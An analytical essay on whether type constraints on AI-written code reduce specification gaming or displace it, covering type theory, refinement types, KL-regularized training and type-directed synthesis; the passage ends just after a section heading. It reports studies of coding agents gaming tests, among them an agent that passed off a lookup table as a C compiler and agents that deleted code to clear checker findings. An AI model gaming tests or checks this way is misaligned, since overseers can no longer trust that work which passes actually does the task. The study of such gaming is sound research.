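# Does restricting AI-written code to well-typed programs reduce specification gaming or move it elsewhere?

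## The question and the terms it needs

A type system is the part of a programming language that sorts values into kinds, such as numbers, text and lists of numbers, and sets rules for what a program may do with each. A type checker applies those rules to a program before anyone runs it, and a program it accepts is called well-typed. Researchers have tried to improve the code that language models write by preventing a model from writing ill-typed code, by showing it the checker's error messages and letting it try again, or by rewarding it during training for code that passes. These methods should produce more well-typed programs. It is less clear that they produce more programs that do what somebody asked for, because a model might write code that satisfies the checker without doing the task.

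Suppose a model has to write a TypeScript function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order. TypeScript is JavaScript with types added. The function's signature, the line that declares its input and output types, specifies that it takes a list of numbers (`number[]`) and returns a list of numbers (`number[]`). Here are three attempts at the body.

```ts
return xs.sort((a, b) => a - b).join(", ");  // rejected
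return xs.sort((a, b) => a - b);             // accepted, and correct
return [];                                   // accepted, and useless
```

The checker rejects the first attempt because `join` turns the list into text, and the signature requires a list. It accepts the other two, including `return []`, which throws the user's data away. The rejected attempt is closer to what the user wanted than `return []` is, because it puts the numbers in the right order and only goes wrong at the end.

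### Type checks and tests

TypeScript's documentation for new programmers defines static checking as detecting errors in code without running it, and static type checking as doing so based on the kinds of values the code operates on. *The Basics*, the first page of the TypeScript handbook, gives examples of the errors this catches: calling something that is not a function, misspelling a method name, and referring to a function but forgetting to call it. But the compiler removes the types before the program runs, so they never change what the program does. By default, it produces runnable JavaScript even from code with type errors. The type `any` also turns off most checking wherever a programmer or a model uses it.

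The bigger limit is that the signature doesn't specify order. Functions that return the list unchanged, return it backwards, or always return `[42]` all have the type `number[]` to `number[]`.

A unit test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected output. For a sorting function, a single test with input `[3, 1, 2]` and expected output `[1, 2, 3]` is enough to catch `return []`. Researchers usually report functional correctness, which means that the code passes the tests for its task. Pass@1 is the share of tasks for which a model's code passes the tests when it gets one attempt at each.

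Tests only sample the possible inputs, though. Calling `xs.sort()` with no comparison rule passes that test, but according to MDN's reference page *Array.prototype.sort()*, JavaScript then compares the numbers as text, so `[1, 30, 4, 21, 100000]` becomes `[1, 100000, 21, 30, 4]`. This is an honest mistake in well-typed code. A function that ignores its input and always returns `[1, 2, 3]` also passes the test, but it is less likely to be an honest mistake.

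Real test suites have holes of this sort. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes one-shot attacks on coding benchmarks, which aim to produce a patch that passes a task's tests but behaves differently from the reference solution. The attacks succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 in DeepSWE and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1.

### Specification gaming

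In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", a definition that later work often cites. Their example is a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it learned to flip the block over. They blame how the designers specified the task, not the learning algorithm, which worked correctly.

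*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) turns this into a test with two conditions: the developers or users did not intend the action, and the action scores highly on some evaluation. The second condition matters here because `return []` is gaming only relative to an evaluation on which it scores highly. It gets a perfect score if the evaluation checks only that the code compiles, or only that no number in the output precedes a smaller one, since an empty list has nothing out of order. It fails the `[3, 1, 2]` test, so it is not gaming relative to that test.

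In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents (language models that can edit files and run commands) large programming projects with a visible test suite, and held back a second suite that tested the same features in combination. One project was a C compiler. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a "compiler" that looked up each input and returned the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure wrapped around the agent had already produced a genuine 7,900-line compiler, which scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but it selected the table because the table scored higher on the visible tests. Requiring well-typed code would not rule out this kind of solution, because a lookup table can be well-typed.

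### Three explanations for a well-typed wrong program

When a model produces a wrong program under a type constraint, the error may have nothing to do with types. The `xs.sort()` mistake is an example, because the constraint didn't cover it and the model would have made it anyway. This kind of mistake is called residual error, and it is common.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested coding agents on competition problems in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests. On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, legitimate but incorrect solutions made up 21% of the total for Codex, 35% for Anthropic's Claude Code and 37% for Google's Gemini CLI. Solutions hardcoded to fit the tests made up 0.7%, 2.1% and 0%. Another 21% of Claude Code's solutions were in a grey area between these, using shortcuts that handle many of the given cases without solving the problem. The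 agents used 2025 models and wrote Python without a type constraint, so these figures are only a rough base rate. Still, they suggest that a wrong program should be presumed an ordinary mistake unless there is evidence otherwise.

Residual error also leaves a predictable pattern. Suppose a model writes 100 drafts, of which 60 are correct, 20 are ill-typed, and 20 are well-typed but wrong. If we discard the ill-typed drafts and draw replacements until all 100 pass the type checker, on average 75 will be correct and 25 wrong. The number of well-typed but wrong programs has risen from 20 to 25 without any change in the model.

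Strictly speaking, this is displacement, a rise in failures of one kind caused by blocking failures of another kind. It is harmless here because total failures fell from 40 to 25 and three-quarters of the well-typed programs are still right. In general, let *v* be the share of drafts that are well-typed and *w* the share that are well-typed and wrong. Filtering changes the failure rate from (1 − *v*) + *w* to *w*/*v*, a drop of (1 − *v*)(1 − *w*/*v*), which is never negative. So if a study blocks type errors and then counts more well-typed wrong programs, the increase is alarming only if the ratio of right to wrong among the well-typed programs has also worsened.

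The constraint itself can make it worse. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one, adds it to the text, and never goes back to change it. Constrained decoding sets a token's probability to zero before the draw if no valid text could follow it. This masking depends only on whether some valid ending exists, not on how likely the model is to write it.

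*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a model writes strings of five binary digits, all 32 equally likely. The rule allows 00000 and every string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. Discarding the invalid strings leaves each valid one with a probability of 1/17. With masking, the model still picks 0 as its first digit half the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros. This gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, more than eight times what it should be. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) formalizes the general point that, to match the model's own distribution over valid texts, the sampler would have to weight each token by the model's chance of reaching a valid ending after it.

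Something similar can happen in the sorting function. Suppose the model has written up to `.join(", ")`. An ideal type-aware mask would allow that, since `.split(", ").map(Number)` would turn the text back into a list, but it wouldn't allow the statement to end there. The model has to add code it would seldom have written otherwise, which may fix the function or break it. For example, `.split(", ").map(s => s.length)` also type-checks, but it returns the length of each number in characters.

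An experimenter can detect distortion by running the same model on the same tasks twice, once with masking and once by filtering finished programs. If the well-typed programs are wrong more often under masking, masking is the cause. This can happen without any reward, and the excess errors should shrink as the sampler gets closer to the model's own distribution over valid programs.

Gaming also requires a process that compares candidates by a score and keeps or reinforces the high scorers. The sign of gaming is that the score rises while an independent measure of the intended result stalls or falls, and this gap should grow with more optimization. Zhao and colleagues measure the gap as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones. More search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings it made the worst cases worse.

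Even so, a gap is weak evidence of deliberate exploitation. When the researchers read the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that far more often the agents had built features that worked individually but failed in combination. Gabor and colleagues also found the opposite problem, in which three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed the hidden tests. A person or a fairly good automated judge therefore still has to look at the code.

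### Where pressure can act

The first place to apply a type checker is during sampling, by masking tokens or filtering finished programs. Masking doesn't change the model's weights, compute a score or compare programs. *Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states that its guarantees concern "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers". Filtering does select programs, but only by whether they pass, and it favours none of those that do. A real sorting function and `return []` both pass, in the proportions in which the model wrote them. So if wrong programs accumulate when masking or filtering is the only intervention, the possible explanations are residual error and distortion. The idea that optimization pressure moves elsewhere when it is blocked is a claim about repair loops and training.

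In a repair loop, an agent writes code, receives the compiler's errors, and edits until no errors remain or it gives up. Du, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Trellis*, ran three open-weight models on C/C++ and TypeScript tasks, and between 24% and 37% of the attempts that ended in a patch introduced at least one compiler error along the way. The loop doesn't change the model's weights, but it does search for code that satisfies a proxy. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) makes this argument about essays that one model rewrites to score well with another. The grader's scores can rise while the writing gets no better, even though the parameters stay fixed.

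When a checker reviews a model's code, the model can easily get rid of an error by deleting the code that contains it. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted violations of project rules, such as layering rules, in 25 proposed code changes and had three Claude models repair them. Most of the violations were not type errors. When the mid-sized model received a commercial checker's findings and the checker's guard against deletions was off, it removed a newly added file in 29 of 125 runs. With the guard on, it did so in 2.

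That looks like an agent gaming a checker. But the same model deleted files in 31 of 125 runs when it had no checker at all, and the largest model did so in 44 runs alone against 17 with the findings and no guard. Only the smallest model deleted more with the findings than without, 19 runs against 13. For the two larger models, then, the checker did not cause the deletions, and without the runs that had no checker nobody could have known that. (Wynter's company sells the checker, which is a reason for some care with the headline repair rates.)

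Pressure is strongest when a model is trained on a reward, because its weights move toward whatever scores well. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its task more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was much larger in their coding tasks than in the others. Masking can also be used during this kind of training. In *GrammarRL* (2026), the model produces only outputs that fit a grammar, and the reward shifts probability among them.

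Whether closing a loophole moves the gaming elsewhere is an empirical question, and results from outside typed code are mixed. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) patched loopholes in simulated rule systems, such as those for drug patents and credit cards, while optimization continued. Later outputs often kept the same exploit in a subtler form, because many patches addressed its visible wording but not its mechanism. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), hardening the test environments cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in task success (83.2% before, 82.8% after). One difference is that the benchmark tested finished models, which could not adapt through further training. That would fit the view that gaming moves only when optimization continues after the patch, but two studies of such different tasks are weak evidence for it.

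Most experiments with type constraints report how often programs compile and pass tests rather than how often gaming occurs, partly because gaming is laborious to identify. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) assembled 517 coding sessions, about half of them containing hacks from a list of 54 kinds that includes gaming with type hints. The best model tested as a detector scored 63%. A failed test under a type constraint may be residual error, distortion or gaming, and the pass rate alone cannot separate them. Each result therefore needs a label for what was counted: failed compilations, failed tests, or gaming that someone found in the code.

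## Theory: which wrong programs a type system can exclude

A type system is sound if no program its checker accepts can cause certain errors at run time. In *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, Milner (1978) proved soundness for a small language with functions, conditionals and recursion. His semantics uses a special value, "wrong", to represent a run-time failure. An expression produces "wrong" only by branching on a condition that is neither true nor false, or by applying something that isn't a function. Milner proved that the value of a well-typed expression always has the expression's type. Since "wrong" has no type, no well-typed expression can evaluate to it.

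Milner's sense of "wrong" is narrow. A sorting function that consists of `return []` never tries to call something that isn't a function, so it cannot go wrong in that sense. Jhala and Vazou (2020), in *Refinement Types*, start from the opposite slogan, "well-typed programs do go wrong", and list ways this happens, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array, or storing a day that doesn't exist in the given month. Their extreme case is a sorting routine that returns a list, as its type requires, but not an ordered rearrangement of the input.

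Type systems can also accept programs that never return. In Milner's system, a computation that runs forever has every type, because it never produces a value of the wrong type. TypeScript similarly accepts `while (true) {}` as the whole body of our sorting function. Under Node.js, it also accepts `process.exit(0)`, which stops the program and reports success. If the test software treats a clean exit as a pass, a well-typed function containing only that line passes every test.

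A sound type checker also rejects some programs that would have run without trouble, along with faulty ones. Milner gives the example of a function that applies another function to both members of a pair. Using it to apply "reverse" to a list of numbers and a list of words would work, but his checker rejects this because the two lists have different types.

### Counting the functions of a type

We can measure how much a type leaves open by counting the functions that have it. We treat two programs as the same function if they give the same output for every input, and we ignore programs that never return. Bool has two values, true and false, so there are four functions from Bool to Bool: one returns its input, one returns the opposite, one always returns true, and one always returns false. A function from two Bools to Bool has four possible input pairs and can give either answer on each, so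 there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. With five Bool inputs, there are more than four billion.

Suppose the user wants "and", which is true only when both inputs are. Only one of the sixteen functions from two Booleans to a Boolean is right, but the type checker accepts all of them. Each test on a new input pair halves the candidates, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1, so four tests identify the right function. Models don't pick functions at random, so a model's error rate need not be fifteen in sixteen. But the type doesn't distinguish "and" from the other fifteen functions, so a model that chooses correctly must be relying on something else.

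Other types exclude many more wrong programs. A generic function must work for elements of any type, and Wadler (1989) showed in *Theorems for free!* that the type of such a function implies a theorem about its behaviour, because of a property called parametricity. For example, a function of type "for all *a*, list of *a* to list of *a*" can only rearrange, repeat or drop elements, because it cannot use any operation specific to their type. It must therefore commute with "map", the operation that applies some function *f* to every element of a list. Mapping *f* after running the generic function gives the same result as mapping *f* before running it.

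For example, reversing the letters a, b, c and then replacing each with its character code gives [99, 98, 97], and so does converting first and then reversing. Wadler contrasts this with a function that removes odd numbers. For the list [1, 2, 3], removing the odd numbers and then adding one to each remaining number gives [3], but adding one first gives [2, 4]. Which elements this function keeps depends on their values, so it can't have the generic type.

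Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge derive that any function of the simplest generic type, "for all *a*, *a* to *a*", must return its argument, so that type has only one function. The theorem allows more functions on lists. Which positions a generic function copies into the output can depend only on the length of the input, so it could reverse the list, duplicate each element or drop everything.

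Parametricity excludes some specification gaming. For example, a generic function can't always return `[1, 2, 3]`, because it has no numbers to put in the list. But it can still be fitted to a test. A function that moves the first element to the end turns `[3, 1, 2]` into `[1, 2, 3]`, so it passes the test from the introduction without comparing any elements.

A sorting function has to compare elements, so its generic type includes a comparison function as an extra input. Wadler points out that a function that removes adjacent duplicates has the same type. The type still prevents the function from returning elements that weren't in its input, which excludes a program that always returns `[42]` but allows one that always returns `[]`.

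Wadler also shows that the theorem fails if the language has an equality test that works on every type, and that unrestricted recursion weakens it. TypeScript is even further from meeting the theorem's conditions, because it accepts `xs.sort()` on a list of any type, since JavaScript can convert any element to text and compare the results. So a generic signature in TypeScript is much weaker evidence about behaviour than the same signature in the language Wadler studied.

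### Adding conditions until only sorting is left

Refinement types add a logical condition to an ordinary type. Jhala and Vazou begin with `int{v: 0 ≤ v}`, the integers that are at least zero, and then add conditions that relate a function's output to its input. We can try to describe sorting with such conditions. For the input `[3, 1, 3]`, the right answer is `[1, 3, 3]`. For each attempt, the table gives a wrong answer that would still satisfy the conditions.

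| Condition on the output | Wrong output it accepts |
|---|---|
| list of numbers | `[42]` |
| ascending | `[]` |
| ascending, same length as the input | `[0, 0, 0]` |
| ascending, same set of elements | `[1, 3]` |
| ascending, same length and same set | `[1, 1, 3]` |
| ascending, and a permutation of the input | none |

*Specifications in Practice*, a course page on the proof language Lean, requires a sorting function's output to be a permutation of its input as well as in ascending order (equal neighbours are allowed). Requiring order alone would accept a function that always returns the empty list.

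Researchers have published the intermediate conditions as types for real sorting functions. In *Predicate Abstraction for Linked Data Structures* (2015), insertion sort has the type "increasing list of the same length", which a function returning zeros also satisfies. The mergesort in *Focusing on Refinement Typing* (2022) has a type that fixes only the length, because the system cannot yet verify order. A function that returns its input unchanged would satisfy that type. *Program Synthesis from Polymorphic Refinement Types* (Polikarpova, Kuraj and Solar-Lezama, 2015) requires an increasing list with the same set of elements. Sets don't record repetitions, so a function that sorted the list but removed duplicates would also satisfy this type.

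The published functions do sort, but their types don't guarantee it. Optimizing against the types alone would not favor functions that sort over well-typed functions that don't.

The last condition in the table comes from *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of Software Foundations, an online textbook on verified programming. It closes the loophole because only one ascending list contains exactly the input's elements with the right number of repetitions. But it covers only the returned value, not side effects or running time. JavaScript's `sort`, for example, also overwrites the list it receives, which a caller who needed the original order would regard as a bug. The chapter notes that you can prove that a program satisfies a specification, but not that the specification is the right one, because the requirement starts as an informal idea in someone's head. It suggests writing the specification in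 two different ways and proving them equivalent, which catches slips but not a misunderstanding that both versions share.

So the loophole closes only when someone has written down the full intention. How hard that is depends on the task. Polikarpova and colleagues give the example of "replicate", which takes a number *n* and a value *x* and returns *n* copies of *x*. Their type requires only a list of length *n*, for *x* of any type, which is enough because a function that works for any type has no other value to put in the list. Sorting needs two conditions. For the C compiler that the Codex agent faked with a lookup table, the condition would be that the machine code does what the source program means, and stating this requires a formal definition of both languages.

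### Why the conditions can't be arbitrarily rich

If types could contain any condition, no checker could always give the right answer. For any program *P*, there would be a type "a number, provided that *P* runs forever", and the number 0 would have this type exactly if *P* never stops. A checker that handled every such type correctly would solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Hondet and Blanqui's *Encoding of Predicate Subtyping with Proof Irrelevance in the λΠ-Calculus Modulo Theory* notes that type checking is undecidable in PVS, a proof assistant whose types can carry such conditions.

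Designers respond by giving up either some expressiveness or some automation. Jhala and Vazou restrict the conditions to a simple logic, roughly linear arithmetic without "for all" or "there exists", for which a solver can always find the answer. They do so partly because verifiers that allow richer conditions, such as Dafny, depend on the solver's heuristics, so a correct program may fail verification for reasons its author can't easily discover. However, many programs have no full specification in such a simple logic, as Polikarpova and colleagues acknowledge. Other designers make the programmer supply a proof, which a checker can verify without having to find it. A talk at ETAPS (2019), a European software conference, presented such a system for PVS.

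A stronger type condition excludes more wrong programs, but it also excludes correct programs that the checker can't confirm or for which a language model can't produce a proof. Whether gaming becomes more or less common among the remaining programs depends on whether the condition excludes a larger share of the wrong programs or of the correct ones.

### How filtering changes the odds of gaming

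Suppose a model writes drafts and we throw away the ill-typed ones. This is exact conditioning: each well-typed program keeps its probability relative to every other well-typed program. Call a program honest if it is a real attempt at the task, and consider the odds of gaming, meaning the number of gaming programs for each honest one. By Bayes' rule,

P(gaming given well-typed) = P(well-typed given gaming) × P(gaming) / P(well-typed).

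The same equation holds with "honest" in place of "gaming". Dividing one by the other cancels P(well-typed) and leaves

**odds after = odds before × P(well-typed given gaming) / P(well-typed given honest).**

Suppose there are 50 honest programs and 10 gaming programs, so the odds of gaming are 0.20. If 40 honest programs and 9 gaming programs type-check, the odds are multiplied by 0.9/0.8 and rise to 9/40, or 0.225. This could happen if the hacks are short, like `return []`, and offer few opportunities for a type error. If instead most of the hacks rely on ill-typed tricks, such as returning an object rigged to compare equal to anything, and only 2 of them type-check, the odds are multiplied by 0.2/0.8 and fall to 2/40, or 0.05.

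So whether filtering raises or lowers the odds of gaming depends on what the hacks look like. It can raise them by at most a factor of 1/P(well-typed given honest), because P(well-typed given gaming) can't exceed 1. In this example that factor is 1.25, which would put the odds at 0.25. If a model rarely makes type errors in honest code, filtering can barely raise the odds. It can lower them to zero if the types enforce a condition that every hack violates.

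### The same relation for an ideally trained model

One might expect training to be worse than filtering, because training applies pressure. For one standard form of training, the mathematics shows otherwise, at least at the optimum. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the original model writes program *y*, let *q*(*y*) be the probability after training, and let *r*(*y*) be the reward. Training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, *β* times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of *q* from *p*. This divergence is the average of log(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)) over programs drawn from *q*, and it measures how far the model has moved. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one program to another can't improve the total, so

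*r*(*y*) − *β* log(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*))

must be the same for every program. Solving for *q* gives

*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula and notes that it covers rewards from automatic checks as well as from human preferences.

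Now let the reward be 1 for a well-typed program and 0 for any other. Every well-typed program gains the same factor, exp(1/*β*), over every ill-typed one, and the well-typed programs keep their proportions among themselves. As *β* shrinks, the probability of an ill-typed program goes to zero and the result approaches exact filtering. In the example with 9 surviving hacks, the odds of a hack rise from 0.20 to 0.21 at *β* = 1 and to 0.225 at *β* = 0.1. With 2 surviving hacks, they fall to 0.11 and 0.05 at the same values of *β*. At the optimum, therefore, a reward for type-checking does nothing to hacks that filtering wouldn't have done.

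Differences in reward make hacks dominate. Suppose the original model writes one hack for every million honest attempts that fail the tests, and training rewards passing the tests with *β* = 0.05. Training multiplies the ratio of hacks to failed honest attempts by exp(20), about 485 million, so the model then writes about 485 hacks for every failed honest attempt. A reward for type-checking can't change the ratio between two programs that both type-check, because it gives them the same score.

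Real training would usually combine types with tests. If we reward passing the tests and also forbid ill-typed programs, the optimum is *p*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) restricted to well-typed programs and rescaled. This is the same distribution we would get by training on the tests alone and then filtering out ill-typed outputs. The odds relation therefore still holds, provided we measure its two probabilities on the model trained on the tests alone.

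This gives a way to test whether a type constraint pushes a model toward well-typed programs that game the tests. Researchers could train one model on tests alone and keep only its well-typed programs, train a second with the type constraint in place, and compare how often the two models' well-typed programs game the tests. If both models reached the exact optimum, the rates would be the same, so any extra gaming in the second model would have to come from the training process.

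### What breaks the relation

Masking during generation doesn't preserve the odds between hacks and honest programs, because it isn't exact conditioning. Suppose that, of the 17 valid five-digit strings from the introduction, 00000 is a hack and the other 16 are honest. Exact filtering gives odds of 1 to 16 for the hack, while masking gives odds of 1 to 1 because it produces 00000 half the time. If 00000 were the honest string and the others were hacks, masking would inflate the honest share instead. The size of these distortions in real code is a question for the decoding experiments.

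An incomplete constrainer, one that blocks some valid programs, causes a different problem because it can block honest programs more often than hacks. The relation still holds, but for the programs the constrainer accepts rather than for all well-typed programs. Suppose a constrainer supports only part of a language, and that part covers all 9 well-typed hacks but only 24 of the 40 well-typed honest programs. The odds of a hack become 9/24, or 0.375, nearly twice what they were before any filtering. This seems to me the most worrying of the purely mechanical effects, since honest solutions to hard tasks tend to need more of the language than `return []` does, though it should shrink as constrainers improve.

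Training itself is harder to analyse, because the formula for *q* describes only the end point, which a run with limited samples may never reach. A program that the model never samples can't earn a reward. And because the same weights generate every program, reinforcing one `return []` may make the model more likely to return empty results elsewhere. If the easiest hack is ill-typed and training blocks it, the model may find a well-typed hack that it would otherwise probably not have explored.

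*SuperHF* (2023) points out that without the KL penalty, maximizing the reward lets the model put all its probability on a single best output. If the reward is for type-checking alone, `return []` and a correct sort both earn the maximum reward, so the reward doesn't determine which one the model ends up with.

### When a proxy is safe to optimize

A proxy is a reward that stands in for what the designer really wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when optimizing a proxy can backfire. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, so a language model is a policy that chooses tokens. The paper calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

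In the paper's example, a robot should clean three rooms, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. This proxy sometimes gives a better policy and a worse one the same score, but it never scores the worse one higher.

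If a program counts as correct only when it is well-typed, type-checking looks like a harmless proxy for correctness, as long as each policy always writes the same program. It could rank two programs the wrong way round only if the lower-ranked one were correct but ill-typed, which is impossible. Type-checking and correctness are therefore an unhackable pair, but the proxy is not much use because it gives `return []` and a correct sort the same score.

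Random choice spoils even this. Compare a policy that always writes `return []` with one that writes a correct sort half the time and ill-typed code the other half. The type checker passes the `return []` policy every time and the mixed policy half the time, but only the mixed policy ever sorts anything. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If the set of policies contains an open set, meaning roughly that every probability can vary a little in any direction, then an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be trivial, giving one of the two rewards the same value for every policy. The policies that give every action some positive probability form an open set, and an unmasked language model's policy is of this kind. (A real network can't adjust every probability independently, so the theorem applies to an idealized model.)

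Skalse and colleagues advise limiting the set of possible policies or the amount of optimization. A hard type constraint limits the policies, and it makes type-checking trivial as a reward because every remaining program passes. It also removes some ways of gaming the tests. But the model can still mix the remaining programs in any proportion, so the theorem applies to the tests within this smaller set. They remain hackable unless they rank policies exactly as the user would.

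Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is strict, perhaps too strict, and that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers an alternative definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. In it, the proxy must correlate with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward below the base policy's.

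We can apply this to the model from the introduction, which wrote 60 correct programs, 20 ill-typed ones and 20 that were well-typed but wrong. Type-checking and correctness have a correlation of about 0.61 in that sample. Exact filtering raises the share of correct programs from 60% to 75%, and the optimum with a KL penalty lies between those two figures, so neither is reward hacking. But a model that always writes `return []` also gets the maximum score for type-checking and is never correct, so the proxy is hackable under this definition too. Whether optimizing for type-checking leads to the good outcome or the bad one depends on how closely the trained model stays to the original.

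Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, get a more alarming result from stronger assumptions. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, but limited resources force trade-offs, and the optimizer raises the proxy as far as it can. If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because the optimizer can otherwise raise the proxy further by shifting resources from omitted attributes to included ones. Under further conditions, including that omitted attributes can fall far enough, the person ends up arbitrarily worse off than at the start.

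A type constraint satisfies one of these assumptions, that something is left out, because the signature of our sorting function doesn't mention order. But it doesn't satisfy the most important one. A type check is pass or fail, so once a program passes, sacrificing correctness gains nothing further. A correct program can also pass as easily as a useless one, so passing the check and being correct don't have to compete for resources.

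The number of compiler errors, by contrast, is a graded score that an agent can often improve by deleting code. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this kind of trade-off, although here the pressure ends when the count reaches zero. They also show that optimizing the proxy is safe if the omitted attributes stay fixed. Filtering has a weak version of this property because it doesn't change the proportions among well-typed programs.

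A small bonus for type-checking on top of a reward for correct answers could be a problem if a model can collect it repeatedly. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a valuable goal through an intermediate state, and rewarding that state even a twentieth as much as the goal makes it optimal to stay there forever. This can't happen if the model submits one program and gets one reward. A correct program would then receive the bonus too, so the bonus gives no reason to prefer `return []` to a solution the model knows to be right.

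Rewarding programs for type-checking can favor a trivial program over a real attempt when the model can rarely solve the task. Suppose a real attempt is correct 2% of the time and type-checks 50% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct program plus 0.05 for any program that type-checks. A real attempt then receives 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.045 on average, less than the 0.05 that `return []` receives every time.

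## Program synthesizers that search by type alone

Long before language models could write code, researchers built program synthesizers, which search for a program that meets a specification. Some take only a type as the specification. *Searching Entangled Program Spaces* (2022) describes the task as enumerating the combinations of functions from a library that have a given type, where the type of each library function is known. The user's intention plays no part in the search, so the results show which programs a type allows when nothing else guides the choice.

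### A type as a theorem

Augustsson's *djinn* (2014) generates code in Haskell, a functional language, by running a theorem prover on a type. This works because types correspond to logic. *Type-Directed Synthesis of Products* (2015) describes the correspondence, in which a type is a theorem and a program of that type is a proof of it. A function from *a* to *b* proves "*a* implies *b*", and a pair proves "*a* and *b*".

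Suppose the goal is a function of type `(a, b) → (b, a)`. The search names the input `p` and looks for a value of type `(b, a)`. That is a pair, so it needs a value of type `b` and a value of type `a`. The second half of `p` has type `b` and the first half has type `a`, which gives the program `\p → (snd p, fst p)`. Only one function has this type, so the search can't pick a wrong one.

*Program Synthesis by Type-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Guo, James and colleagues, 2019) reports that for the type `a → [a]`, Djinn returns a function that ignores its input and always returns the empty list. Someone who asks for this type probably wants a list with the input in it. But a function that always returns the empty list is also a valid proof, and a theorem prover only needs to find one. A variant of Djinn, Hackage's *djinn-th-0.0.1*, can return a list of expressions, which leaves the choice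 to the user.

### One query by hand

In a small example query from Guo and colleagues, the user wants a function, `firstJust`, that takes a default value and a list in which some entries may be missing, and returns the first present entry, or the default if there is none. In Haskell, a present entry looks like `Just 1` and a missing one is `Nothing`. The function's type is `a → [Maybe a] → a`.

Let the inputs be `def` and `mbs`, and let the library have four functions. `catMaybes` keeps the values that are present, and `head` returns the first element of a list and crashes if the list is empty. `listToMaybe` also returns the first element but gives `Nothing` for an empty list, and `fromMaybe` replaces a missing value with a default. If we search programs in order of how many names they contain, starting with the fewest, these are the first four of the right type. The last column gives their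 results for the default `0` and the list `[Nothing, Just 1]`.

| Names | Program | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `def` | ignores the list and always returns the default | 0 |
| 3 | `head (catMaybes mbs)` | ignores the default, crashes if every entry is missing | 1 |
| 4 | `fromMaybe def (head mbs)` | looks only at the first entry, crashes on an empty list | 0 |
| 5 | `fromMaybe def (listToMaybe (catMaybes mbs))` | as intended | 1 |

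All four are well-typed, and the intended program comes last. Searching from small to large helps avoid needless complexity, but it also favours degenerate programs, because a program that ignores an input needs fewer names than one that uses it.

### Adding examples

One remedy is to ask the user for examples as well as a type. Peter-Michael Osera and Steve Zdancewic did this in Myth, a synthesizer for recursive functions that they published in 2015 and tried on more than 40 benchmark programs. When Myth splits the goal into smaller ones, it splits the examples too. If it treats empty and non-empty lists separately, it sends the examples with an empty input to one branch and the rest to the other. Each branch is then a smaller problem, and Myth can drop a partial program as soon as it conflicts with an example.

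In our query, the example in the table's last column rules out `def` and `fromMaybe def (head mbs)`. It leaves `head (catMaybes mbs)`, which gives the right answer on that example but crashes when every entry is missing. Adding a second example, with an empty list as input and the default as the expected result, rules out that program too.

Now suppose the library also has `last`, which returns the last element of a list, and `:`, which puts an element at the front. Then `last (def : catMaybes mbs)` passes both examples and is no longer than the intended program. It uses both inputs and never crashes on an ordinary finite list, but it returns the last value that is present instead of the first. We would only notice with an example that has two different values present. So the examples remove the crude answers, but the wrong programs that still pass are harder to spot.

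Frankle, Osera and colleagues (2016) showed in *Example-directed synthesis* that examples can in general be interpreted as refinement types. An example is then a condition that fixes the output for one input and does not constrain the output for any other.

### Adding conditions to the type

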